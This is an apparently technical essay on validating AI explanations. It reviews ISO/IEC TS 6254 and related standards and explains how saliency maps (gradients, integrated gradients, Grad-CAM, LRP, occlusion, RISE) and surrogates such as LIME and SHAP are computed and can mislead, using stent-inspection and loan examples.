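ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is a technical specification that deals directly with explanations. It was published in September 2025, the month after Zanon Diaz and colleagues' paper. It is intended to describe methods and give guidance on which ones suit which purposes. It defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. About nine pages cover post-hoc methods, both local and global.

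It also divides the term "black box" into two, which helps in deciding who can test an explanation. Outsiders can obtain only the outputs of a "closed box", as when a bank sends applications to a scoring company and receives numbers back. An "opaque box" is hard to understand even for someone who can inspect its internals. The stent network is opaque even to its developers, but they can compute its gradients, which the bank cannot do for the scoring company's model.

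The most important definition for validation is that of an explanation, which TS 6254 defines as a way of expressing a "rationale" or a "justification" that humans can understand. A rationale for a single decision identifies causes that affected how the system reached it. A justification only needs to be sufficient for choosing that decision, "without assumption" about which causes had an effect. When the stent network rejects a scratched part because of glare from a clamp, "there is a scratch on the strut" can be a justification, because a scratch is reason enough to reject a stent. It is not a rationale, because the scratch hardly influenced the score.

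A provider could therefore call an unfaithful account an explanation and still be using the term as TS 6254 defines it. The same account could fail under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", because a justification need not describe them. A provider that cites TS 6254 would need to specify whether its tool produces justifications or rationales, because a justification needs a test of whether the reason is good enough, while a rationale needs a test of whether the model used it.

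The specification says that an explanation for an end user, such as a loan applicant, may select factors that the person can control and may "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness". If Alice's age and savings both lowered her score, hearing about her savings is more useful to her because she cannot change her age. But choosing among factors that affected the score is different from naming one that did not. If the model ignored her savings, advice to save more would be easy to understand and within her control, but it would not help her get the loan.

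TS 6254 gives three examples of what explanations can help achieve: finding out why the system made a mistake, checking that a decision was based on the right reasons, and making people more confident in the system. The persuasive stent heatmap would achieve only the third, because inspectors who see red on a scratch trust the network more, while the map hides the faulty reasoning that an engineer needs to find. A provider that measured only confidence would still record a success.

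Two of its other definitions are closer to something a laboratory could measure:

- **Behavioural accuracy** is the match between the outcomes to which an explanation leads and the decisions the system actually makes. For a surrogate of the loan model, this is close to fidelity, so the two different decision trees that each agreed with the model on 97% of applicants would score equally well. A heatmap does not lead to any outcome until someone adds a rule, for example that erasing the red patch should reverse the rejection.
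- **Simulatability** is people's ability to apply the stated criteria in their heads and arrive at the output. A short decision tree does well here, whether or not the complex model works in the same way.

The definitions do not include a minimum value that an explanation has to reach. TS 6254 also contains about two pages on evaluating the "explainability component" and an annex on concerns and limitations. It treats that component as an item that a company develops, evaluates and deploys in its own right. The stent manufacturer could usefully follow this precedent by giving the heatmap software its own requirements, test report and version number instead of treating it as a display feature of the network. However, the specification is guidance for many methods and audiences, so it is unlikely to provide a passing score that would suit both a stent inspector and a loan applicant.

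### Evaluation guides and the draft on transparency

ISO/IEC TS 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024) gives organisations guidance on using a quality model to evaluate AI systems. A replacement is in preparation and, according to ISO, will contain quality measures for the models in ISO/IEC 25059. These could include a measure of transparency, because transparency is in the quality model. A measure of explanation faithfulness is less likely, because the model has no characteristic for faithfulness.

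EN ISO/IEC 12792 sets out a taxonomy, or structured vocabulary, for what an organisation discloses about an AI system (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers the system, its model and its data, and how the developer verified and validated them. The stent manufacturer could use the headings to organise its instructions for use and technical documentation, and could record a heatmap test under validation. The manufacturer would still have to define the test and decide what result is good enough.

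JTC 21 also plans a standard on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems, which Zanon Diaz and colleagues list as JT021025. It could help the manufacturer show that the network finds scratches, but a network can do this accurately while its heatmap highlights the wrong place.

The draft closest to the AI Act's rules on explanations is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Such a standard could turn the general wording of Articles 13 and 14 into requirements that a laboratory can check, either by setting limits for particular uses or by prescribing how each provider sets and defends its own. The second option seems more realistic because explanations serve such different purposes. Until the Commission cites a final text, the draft gives no presumption of conformity, and a provider that wants to call its heatmap validated has to choose the test, set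 the limit and justify both to the authorities.

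## How saliency maps are computed

All saliency methods produce one number per pixel, but they measure different things. Some estimate how the model's score would react to a tiny change in a pixel, while others divide the score among the pixels or record how it changes when part of the photograph is removed. The maps look much alike once software turns the numbers into colours. A provider that wants to test a heatmap has to know what its method measures, because a map that correctly shows one of these quantities can be misleading if read as another.

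In the formulas, $x$ is the photograph, $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, and $S(x)$ is the network's score for one class, such as "defective".

### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest method uses the gradient and nothing else:

$$M_i(x)=\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

$M_i$ is the rate at which the score changes as pixel $i$ gets very slightly brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justifies this measure by comparison with a weighted sum. If a model multiplied each pixel by a weight and added up the results, the size of each weight would show how much that pixel mattered. A deep network is very different from a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it for images very close to a given photograph, and the gradient supplies the weights. The map therefore shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed a little,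 which are not necessarily the pixels that produced the score.

Gradient maps tend to look speckled, with bright dots scattered over the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced one possible cause. They moved from one image to another that a person could not tell apart from it, and the gradient at a single pixel swung sharply along the way, although the network classified every image in between correctly. Their remedy was to add random noise to the photograph $n$ times and average the resulting maps:

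$$\hat M_i(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}M_i(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The number now measures how fast the score would change, averaged over noisy copies of the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the brightness range worked well, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 copies. They judged both settings by eye because they had no correct maps to compare with. They acknowledged that the speckle might accurately describe the network, in which case smoothing removes information. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range, for example to values darker than black, so the average includes gradients at images that no camera could produce.

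### A score that has stopped rising

Suppose that $x$ is the depth of a scratch and that the defect score is

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x).$$

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The score therefore rises from 0 to 1 as the depth goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for anything deeper. At a depth of 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0. An engineer could easily conclude that the scratch had no influence, even though the score would have been 0 without it.

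Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function to show the problem with using gradients to measure contribution. The effect, known as saturation, also occurs in real networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) tracks the output of an image classifier as a photograph fades in from black. The score for the correct class rises early, then levels off before the photograph is fully visible. In the scratch example, the gradient of 0 is correct because a slightly deeper scratch would not change the score, but the engineer can't use it to find out what produced the score.

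### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed adding up gradients along the whole route from a reference input, the baseline $x'$, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the baseline fades into the photograph. The formula averages the gradient at pixel $i$ over that fade and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness. The result is the share of the score difference between baseline and photograph attributed to pixel $i$. These shares add up exactly to $S(x)-S(x')$, a property called completeness.

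For the scratch of depth 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 during the first half of the route and 0 during the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. With a baseline of 1, the gradient is 0 along the whole route, so the attribution is 0. The table lists a few other settings.

| Calculation at $x=2$ | Result | What the result describes |
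|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | Effect of a slightly deeper scratch |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=0.5$ | about 0.02 | The same, averaged over noisy depths |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | Rise in score since there was no scratch |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0.5 | 0.5 | Rise in score since a shallow scratch |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 1 | 0 | Rise in score since a scratch of depth 1 |

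Every row is a correct calculation on the same model and input. A reader who learns only that the scratch "contributed 0" cannot tell whether the network ignores scratches or someone chose a baseline of 1. Checking completeness does not reveal the choice either, because $f(2)-f(1)$ is 0.

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline, and advise developers to check that the model's score for it is close to zero. But the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ is zero wherever the photograph is black, so a dark crack in a bright stent could cause the stent to be rejected and still receive almost no attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example in which the baseline is zero, so a patient's blood sugar would get no attribution if it were zero, although that level is fatal.

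The article tries several replacements. An image with every pixel as far as possible from the original has no blind spot, but it contains too much information about the original to represent absence well. A blurred copy removes content more naturally but favours fine detail over smooth areas. Random noise has blind spots in random places, but averaging over many noisy baselines reduces them. Averaging over training images is another option, though the calculation takes longer to converge. The article does not name a best choice. For the stent factory, photographs of flawless stents seem a sensible baseline, because the map could then be used to examine why this stent failed when others pass. Choosing a baseline means deciding what the map is for, and the manufacturer should document that decision.

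Software approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation model needed up to 1,000. Comparing the total with the correct value is easy to automate and belongs in a test report, but it shows only that the arithmetic is accurate.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the network's internal layers instead of its pixels. A convolutional network turns a photograph into a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which records where a certain learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute a weight for each grid $A^k$ in the last convolutional layer and then combine the grids:

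$$w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_kA^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The first step averages the gradient over the grid, so $w_k$ measures how much the score would rise if the network detected pattern $k$ slightly more strongly everywhere. The second step multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets negative totals to zero. The map shows where the photograph contains patterns that generally favour the class.

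Each pattern has a single weight for the whole image, so if a bright line counts as a defect on a strut but is harmless on the clamp, the saliency map cannot reflect the difference. The last step also removes negative values, so a region that counted strongly against a defect looks the same as a region with no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values on purpose, because they wanted to locate objects and such regions probably belonged to other classes.

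### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. In the version that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, use to introduce the idea, each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they fed into it:

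$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_iw_{ik}}{\sum_h a_hw_{hk}},\qquad R_i=\sum_k R_{i\leftarrow k}$$

$R_k$ is the share, or relevance, that neuron $k$ has received, $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection between them. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the score. A pixel's number is the share of the score that this rule assigns to it.

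Other rules also preserve the total. For a neuron with relevance 0.8 and two inputs that contributed +3 and −1, the basic rule gives the inputs 1.2 and −0.4. The "alpha-beta" rule, which *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) describes, handles positive and negative contributions separately. With the common setting of 2 and 1, it gives 1.6 and −0.8. With 1 and 0, it ignores negative contributions and gives 0.8 and 0. Each pair adds up to 0.8, but the second input counts against the decision in the first two results and is irrelevant in the third. Bach and colleagues acknowledged that preserving the total neither singles out one solution nor guarantees a meaningful one.

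LRP has no explicit baseline, but according to *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022), several of its rules follow from different choices of a reference point inside the network. Developers also mix rules. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses one rule for the final layer and another for the convolutional layers. A test report that names only "LRP" therefore doesn't give enough information to reproduce the map.

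Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They construct two small networks that produce the same output for every input, yet LRP gives them different attributions. One could reply that the networks reach their outputs by different internal steps, so explanations of those steps should differ. Which view is right depends on whether the provider wants to explain the network's behaviour or its internal computation.

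### Occlusion and random masking

The remaining methods need only the network's outputs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the score at each position. If $x_{\setminus r}$ is the photograph with region $r$ covered, the attribution is the drop

$$O_r=S(x)-S(x_{\setminus r}).$$

In one of their pictures, of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply and changed the network's answer to "tennis ball". Occlusion is the easiest of these methods to interpret, because each value is the drop in the score when a patch of a given size and colour covers that spot. It is also slow, since a square 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time needs 441 runs to cover a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels.

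Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once. Their procedure draws a random 7-by-7 grid in which each cell is on or off with equal probability, enlarges it to a soft-edged mask, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the photograph by it, so that hidden areas turn black. They repeated this 4,000 times for one network and 8,000 times for another. With $m$ for the mask and $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the value of a pixel is

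$$R_i=\mathbb E\big[S(x\odot m)\,\big|\,m_i=1\big],$$

which *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes as the mean prediction when a given pixel is included. It is an average score, whereas occlusion measures a drop in the score. If a network answered 0.9 to every image, all its pixels would get a RISE value of 0.9, although none of them influenced anything. Only the differences between pixels carry information. Because the average comes from a sample of masks, Petsiuk and colleagues also found some maps with background noise that the procedure could not remove.

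The baseline problem also arises when choosing what to put in the hidden area. In the scratch example, replacing a depth of 2 with 0 lowers the score by 1, while replacing it with 1 leaves the score unchanged. The replacement can also introduce new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if an oval piece of a picture appears on a plain background, a classifier may label it a balloon. A network trained on photographs of whole stents has not been trained on half-black ones, so its score for a half-black stent may be a poor guide to the original.

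### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

The papers that introduced these methods date from 2013 to 2018, and the methods are still in everyday use. Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM in their 2026 study of semiconductor wafers, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, presents RISE. LRP is under active development. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs it on the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps for computing gradients.

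Popularity is a poor guide to choosing a method. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) found that Grad-CAM and LRP were the two most widely used methods in brain-scan research, then tested them on scans from about 45,000 people. They trained networks to predict measurements of single brain regions, after statistically removing the part of each measurement that was predictable from the rest of the brain. Blanking out the region made the networks' predictions nearly worthless, so any attribution elsewhere had to be an error of the explanation method. Grad-CAM often missed the region, and LRP with its usual rules highlighted large areas unrelated to the task. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate, and Siegel and colleagues recommend it for this kind of scan.

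The recommendation does not hold for other images. When the researchers repeated the comparison on ordinary photographs, Grad-CAM and LRP did well and SmoothGrad did worse. They suspect that developers had tuned Grad-CAM and LRP to pictures of distinct objects with sharp edges. Stent photographs also have sharp edges, but a hairline scratch is hardly a distinct object. The manufacturer therefore cannot tell from either result which method will work on its own photographs.

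Siegel and colleagues recommended SmoothGrad partly because it needs no baseline. Multiplying the gradient by the input also performed well on the scans, but it implicitly compares each point with an intensity of zero, which in a brain scan means tissue outside the brain or a recording fault. SmoothGrad maps, however, must be smoothed and thresholded afterwards to be readable, which introduces other choices.

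### From numbers to colours

A colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so most methods produce three attributions per pixel, which the software has to merge to display the map. Suppose they are +3, −3 and 0. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value, which is 3. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) adds the absolute values, which gives 6. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* takes the absolute value of the sum, which is 0. The same pixel can therefore appear moderately important, very important or unimportant, depending on how the software merges the values.

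Dropping the signs also merges evidence for and against the decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows its maps both with absolute values and with separate colours for positive and negative values. The difference can matter to an expert. In an eye-disease example, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive attributions at the edges of retinal lesions and negative ones in the interiors, and concluded that the network focused on the boundaries. A map of absolute values would have highlighted the whole lesion.

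A few pixels usually have far larger values than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues note that without a correction the map may be almost entirely black. The standard correction treats all values above the 99th percentile as equal. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that gives about 500 pixels the same maximum colour, enough to hide the difference between a thin scratch and a patch of glare. The software then stretches each map to the full colour scale, so every map has some bright red, even if no pixel had much effect on the score. An inspector therefore cannot compare the red on one stent with the red on the next.

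Some methods multiply the map by the photograph, which makes it look crisper. Smilkov and colleagues caution that the sharp edges may come from the photograph, and that black pixels vanish from the map, as they do with a black baseline. A typical Grad-CAM map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of a standard image, so a scratch three pixels wide is well below its resolution. When the map is enlarged, interpolation blends the cells into smooth contours that suggest a much more precise location than the grid can provide.

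Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, measured how much the display affects people's judgement of saliency maps. They split 90 people into three equal groups and showed them Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or binary masks. For each picture, participants saw nine versions with different thresholds or colour ranges and picked those that captured the object well. When a map overlapped only slightly with the object, the type of display made little difference. As the overlap grew, approval rose faster for heatmaps and contours than for masks. For one map of a polar bear, a participant who saw heatmaps accepted six of the nine versions, and one who saw masks accepted three. People were also more forgiving of maps that spilled over the object's edges than of maps that covered too little of it.

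The participants judged how plausible the maps were, so the experiment does not show whether the maps were faithful. But it means a provider could improve users' opinion of an explanation by changing the colour range, so the display settings should be fixed before any test with users.

### What a correct map leaves out

Even if the manufacturer has made all these choices well and the map correctly marks a scratched strut, the inspector still does not know which property of the scratch mattered. Similarly, the heatmaps in Kauffmann and colleagues' study did not show that the detector relied on very fine detail. Selvaraju and colleagues make the same point with a picture of a cat. Grad-CAM easily locates the animal, but its coarse map leaves it unclear why the network classified it as "tiger cat". They combined Grad-CAM with a finer map on which stripes and pointed ears stood out, but it is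 still the viewer's interpretation that the stripes are the reason.

Maps also give each region a separate number, so they cannot show that two regions work together. For example, a network might reject a stent if it detects either of two scratches. Covering one scratch leaves the score unchanged because the other is enough, so an occlusion map made with a small square is blank at both, although together they decide the outcome. If the network instead rejects only when both scratches are present, covering either one reduces the score to zero, and the two drops add up to twice the original score.

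Methods whose scores must add up to the total rely on a convention to divide credit between inputs that interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients credits the entire output to the first input, while the Shapley-Shubik method, which belongs to the same family as SHAP, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective", and concede in their conclusion that integrated gradients does not address interactions or the logic of the network.

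A map also doesn't show the inspector what would have changed the decision. For the scratch of depth 2, integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 attributes the whole score to depth, yet halving the depth would leave the score at 1. The score starts to fall only when the depth is less than 1, and the attribution doesn't show this threshold. The manufacturer has to change the input and run the network again to find it, as a bank would to give the kind of explanation suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

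## How surrogate models are built

LIME builds a local surrogate for each decision it explains. SHAP also explains one decision at a time, but it is a surrogate only in a limited sense. For LIME, SHAP and global surrogates, the explanation depends on which inputs the engineer tries, how much weight each input gets, and what the software substitutes for a missing feature. Changing these settings can remove a feature from an explanation or reverse the ranking of features, even though the model stays the same.

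### LIME step by step

LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it works with any classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. For the stent photograph, it works as follows:

1. The software divides the photograph into segments of similar neighbouring pixels ("superpixels") and gives each segment a switch. At 1 the segment keeps its pixels, and at 0 it turns grey.
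2. It sets the switches at random to make, say, 5,000 altered photographs.
3. It runs the network on each one and records the defect score.
4. It gives each altered photograph a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. It selects a few segments, for example ten, and fits a weighted sum of their switches to the recorded scores.

The last step minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

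where $f(z)$ is the network's score for the altered photograph $z$, $z'$ is its list of switches, $g$ is the weighted sum, and $D(x,z)$ is the distance from the original $x$. The kernel width $\sigma$ determines how quickly a photograph's weight falls with distance. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. A large coefficient for the segment over the scratched strut means that the score tended to be higher when that segment was visible.

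Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits. Switching segments on and off cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tint is in every segment. A weighted sum may also fit badly if the model's behaviour is complicated even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered samples and showing the result to the user. An inspector could then disregard a map whose weighted sum matched the network poorly.

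### How LIME's settings shape the result

LIME gives each segment one coefficient, so if a segment covers both the scratch and the glare of the clamp, the engineer cannot tell which of them mattered. LIME's results also depend on what replaces a hidden segment. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe a version of LIME that fills hidden segments with an average of neighbouring pixels instead of grey. On a stent, an average could blend a thin scratch into the metal, while grey would leave a hole in the strut that the network might treat as a defect. Saliency maps have the same problem with the choice of baseline, and the two kinds of method are closely related. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that, for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each segment.

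For a table of numbers, LIME uses bands of values instead of segments. By default it divides each feature at the quartiles of the training data, which gives four bands, and a feature's switch is 1 if the sampled applicant falls into the same band as Alice. The coefficient for savings therefore compares Alice's savings band with all the other bands and does not measure the effect of one more euro.

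The kernel width is the hardest setting to choose. If it is very large, the simple model has to describe the whole complex model. If it is very small, only samples that share all of Alice's boxes count, so every switch is 1 and the fit has nothing to compare. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME returns between these extremes when the complex model is itself a weighted sum, $f(x)=a_1x_1+\dots+a_dx_d+b$. With many samples, the coefficient of feature $j$ approaches

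$$\beta_j=-\frac{a_j\,\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)}.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the share of the weighted samples that fall inside the box, and $\theta_j$ depends on where the box lies relative to the centre of those samples. The formula amounts to $a_j$ times the difference between the feature's average value inside the box and outside it.

By this result, a feature that the model ignores ($a_j=0$) correctly gets a coefficient of zero. But the size of a coefficient is a poor guide to importance. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on the model $10x_1-10x_2$, which relies equally on two of its ten features. With a kernel width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

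For example, suppose the loan model is a weighted sum in which savings reduce the risk. The average applicant has €1,000 in savings, Alice has €2,500, and her box runs from €1,000 to €3,000. A wide kernel centres the weighted samples near €1,000 and a narrow one near €2,500. At some width in between, the centre is €2,000, the middle of the box. Average savings are then the same inside the box as outside, so the coefficient is zero however heavily the model relies on savings. At smaller widths, the formula gives a coefficient with the opposite sign from the one at larger widths. Depending on the width, the bank could tell Alice that her savings band lowers her risk, raises it or has no effect.

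The proof covers only linear models and a slightly simplified version of LIME. Linear models should be easy for a linear surrogate to explain, yet the surrogate's score for the explained input generally differs from the model's, however many samples the software draws. Garreau and von Luxburg expect larger problems with more complex models, and they found no principled way to choose the width. LIME's default width depends only on the number of features, so a provider would have to repeat the explanation at several widths and report what changes.

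Random variation is easier to control. Garreau and von Luxburg derive a bound on it that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve the bound. For stability, Sovrano and colleagues rate LIME 1 out of 5 and SHAP 4 out of 5. They reached these scores by revising estimates from ChatGPT against the literature, so the scores summarise published opinion and are not measurements.

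### Shapley values

SHAP is based on a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. Lundberg and Lee treat the features as the players and the model's score as the proceeds. With $M$ features forming the set $N$, the attribution to feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

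The value function $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The formula calculates how much the score changes when feature $i$ is added and averages this change over all possible orders of adding the features.

Suppose a loan model uses two yes/no features, whether an applicant has no savings and whether their current account is overdrawn. Its risk score is 0 with neither problem, 10 with no savings, 20 with an overdrawn account and 60 with both. Alice has both problems, and the baseline is an applicant with neither. The lack of savings adds 10 to the score if it is counted first (from 0 to 10) and 40 if it is counted second (from 20 to 60), so its attribution is the average, 25. The overdrawn account adds 20 or 50, so its attribution is 35. The two attributions add up to Alice's score of 60.

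A second model simply adds 25 points for no savings and 35 for an overdrawn account. SHAP gives Alice the same explanation for both models, although they score other applicants differently.

| Applicant's problems | First model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| No savings only | 10 | 25 |
| Overdrawn account only | 20 | 35 |
| Both | 60 | 60 |

If the bank refuses anyone who scores above 30, Alice could get the loan under the first model by building up savings, which would reduce her score to 20. Under the additive model, her score would still be 35, and the bank would refuse her again. She cannot tell from the attribution of 25 which outcome to expect.

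The attributions hide an interaction. In the first model, the two problems together add 30 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP gives each feature half of those 30 points. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) reports a study in which 34 people were shown a similar model, where fever and cough together raised the risk of a disease by 60 points. Participants most often divided the 60 points equally, as SHAP does. This is evidence that the rule is plausible, but it does not help Alice predict what the model would do. The paper also proposes SHAP interaction values, which report such effects separately. For Alice, they would be 10 for savings alone, 20 for the account alone and 30 for the combination, which is enough to tell the two models apart. In models with more features, however, they cover only interactions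 between pairs of features.

Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley formula by proving that it gives the only additive attribution with three properties. The attributions add up to the score, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof takes the value function as given, so it does not determine what a missing feature means.

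### What to put in place of a missing feature

In the example, a missing feature simply had the value "no". Savings of €2,500 have no such "off" position, so the software has to average over values that savings might have taken. It can do so in two ways:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\big].$$

The marginal version keeps Alice's known entries $x_S$ and draws the missing ones $X_{\bar S}$ from all applicants. The conditional version draws them only from applicants who share her known entries. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

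Suppose a model uses only savings and adds 10 points of risk for applicants who have none. Half of all applicants have no savings, and the same half are overdrawn. Alice is in that half, so her score is 10, compared with an average of 5. Marginal SHAP attributes all 5 extra points to savings and none to the overdraft. Conditional SHAP attributes 2.5 points to each, even though the model doesn't use overdrafts, because being overdrawn implies that Alice has no savings.

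Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults on data from the lender LendingClub, then changed applicants' features to the average value one at a time, starting with the feature that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. In a second experiment, they simulated patients' response to a drug from the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000. The conditional ranking identified more of the 40 because it shared credit among correlated genes instead of following the particular ones the model used.

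The loan result is weaker evidence than it looks because the model was linear. For a linear model, a feature's marginal attribution equals the change in the model's output (before conversion to a probability) when that feature moves to its average, so the test favored the marginal ranking almost by definition. A stronger argument for marginal attribution is that a bank explaining its own model should not blame a decision on an entry the model never used. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment supports this argument.

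The marginal version combines entries that may never occur together. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of teenage grandmothers. It argues that such cases matter little if the aim is to reproduce the model's decision boundary, but can cause problems if the aim is to explain the wider system in which the model operates.

Providers can easily misreport which version of SHAP they used. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional expectation, but their approximation assumes that features are independent, which makes the calculation marginal. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for reporting such assumptions. By that standard, a test report that identifies its method only as "SHAP" is as incomplete as one that identifies it only as "LRP".

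### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

An exact calculation needs the value of every subset of features. A loan model with 16 entries has 65,536 subsets, and if the bank fills in missing entries from 100 other applicants, it has to run the model about 6.5 million times to explain one decision. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, evaluates a random sample of subsets and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does. It gives a subset with $s$ of the $M$ features the weight

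$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

With four features, KernelSHAP gives a subset of one or three features a weight of 0.25 and a subset of two a weight of 0.125. It gives nearly empty subsets as much weight as nearly full ones, whereas LIME gives more weight to samples close to the original input.

Random sampling is one reason Alice could receive two lists of reasons that share no entries. A common remedy is to draw each subset together with its complement, the features it leaves out. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that this pairing gives the same estimates as fitting a more flexible formula that includes interactions between pairs of features, which helps explain why the pairing improves accuracy. A provider that uses KernelSHAP can reduce the variation further with more samples, and should report how much remains.

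TreeSHAP avoids sampling subsets, but it works only on decision trees and models that combine many of them, which are common in lending. Lundberg and colleagues used it to explain a decision of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. TreeSHAP has two versions that treat missing features differently. The interventional version fills them in from a set of background applicants, as marginal SHAP does. When a split uses a missing feature, the path-dependent version follows both branches and weights each by the share of training applicants who took it, so the result can depend on the order of the tree's splits.

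For example, a model might score applicants 60 if they have no savings and are overdrawn, and 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants have no savings, half are overdrawn, and 40% are both, so the average score is 24. A tree that checks savings first and a tree that checks for an overdraft first can both implement this model. They give every applicant the same score, but path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the two problems in opposite orders for Alice, who has both.

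| Calculation for Alice, who has both problems | No savings | Overdrawn account |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree checks savings first | 27 | 9 |
| Path-dependent, tree checks the account first | 9 | 27 |
| Interventional, either tree | 18 | 18 |

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), by researchers at the lender Discover Financial Services, shows the same effect with two trees that compute an identical function. It also proves that path-dependent TreeSHAP does not in general approach either the marginal or conditional values, even with unlimited data. The effect matters in lending because US law requires banks to tell refused applicants the main factors behind the refusal. The interventional version gives both trees the same attributions, but it needs a large set of background applicants because the variance of its error is inversely proportional to the set's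 size.

### Whether SHAP is a surrogate

KernelSHAP is a surrogate method because it fits a simple function to a model's outputs. Fumagalli and colleagues define Shapley values as the coefficients of the weighted sum that best approximates the value function while matching the full score exactly. In the first two-feature example, the best weighted sum has coefficients of 25 and 35. It matches the model for applicants with both problems or neither, and is 15 points too high for applicants with only one. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes such a fit as a summary of each feature's average contribution.

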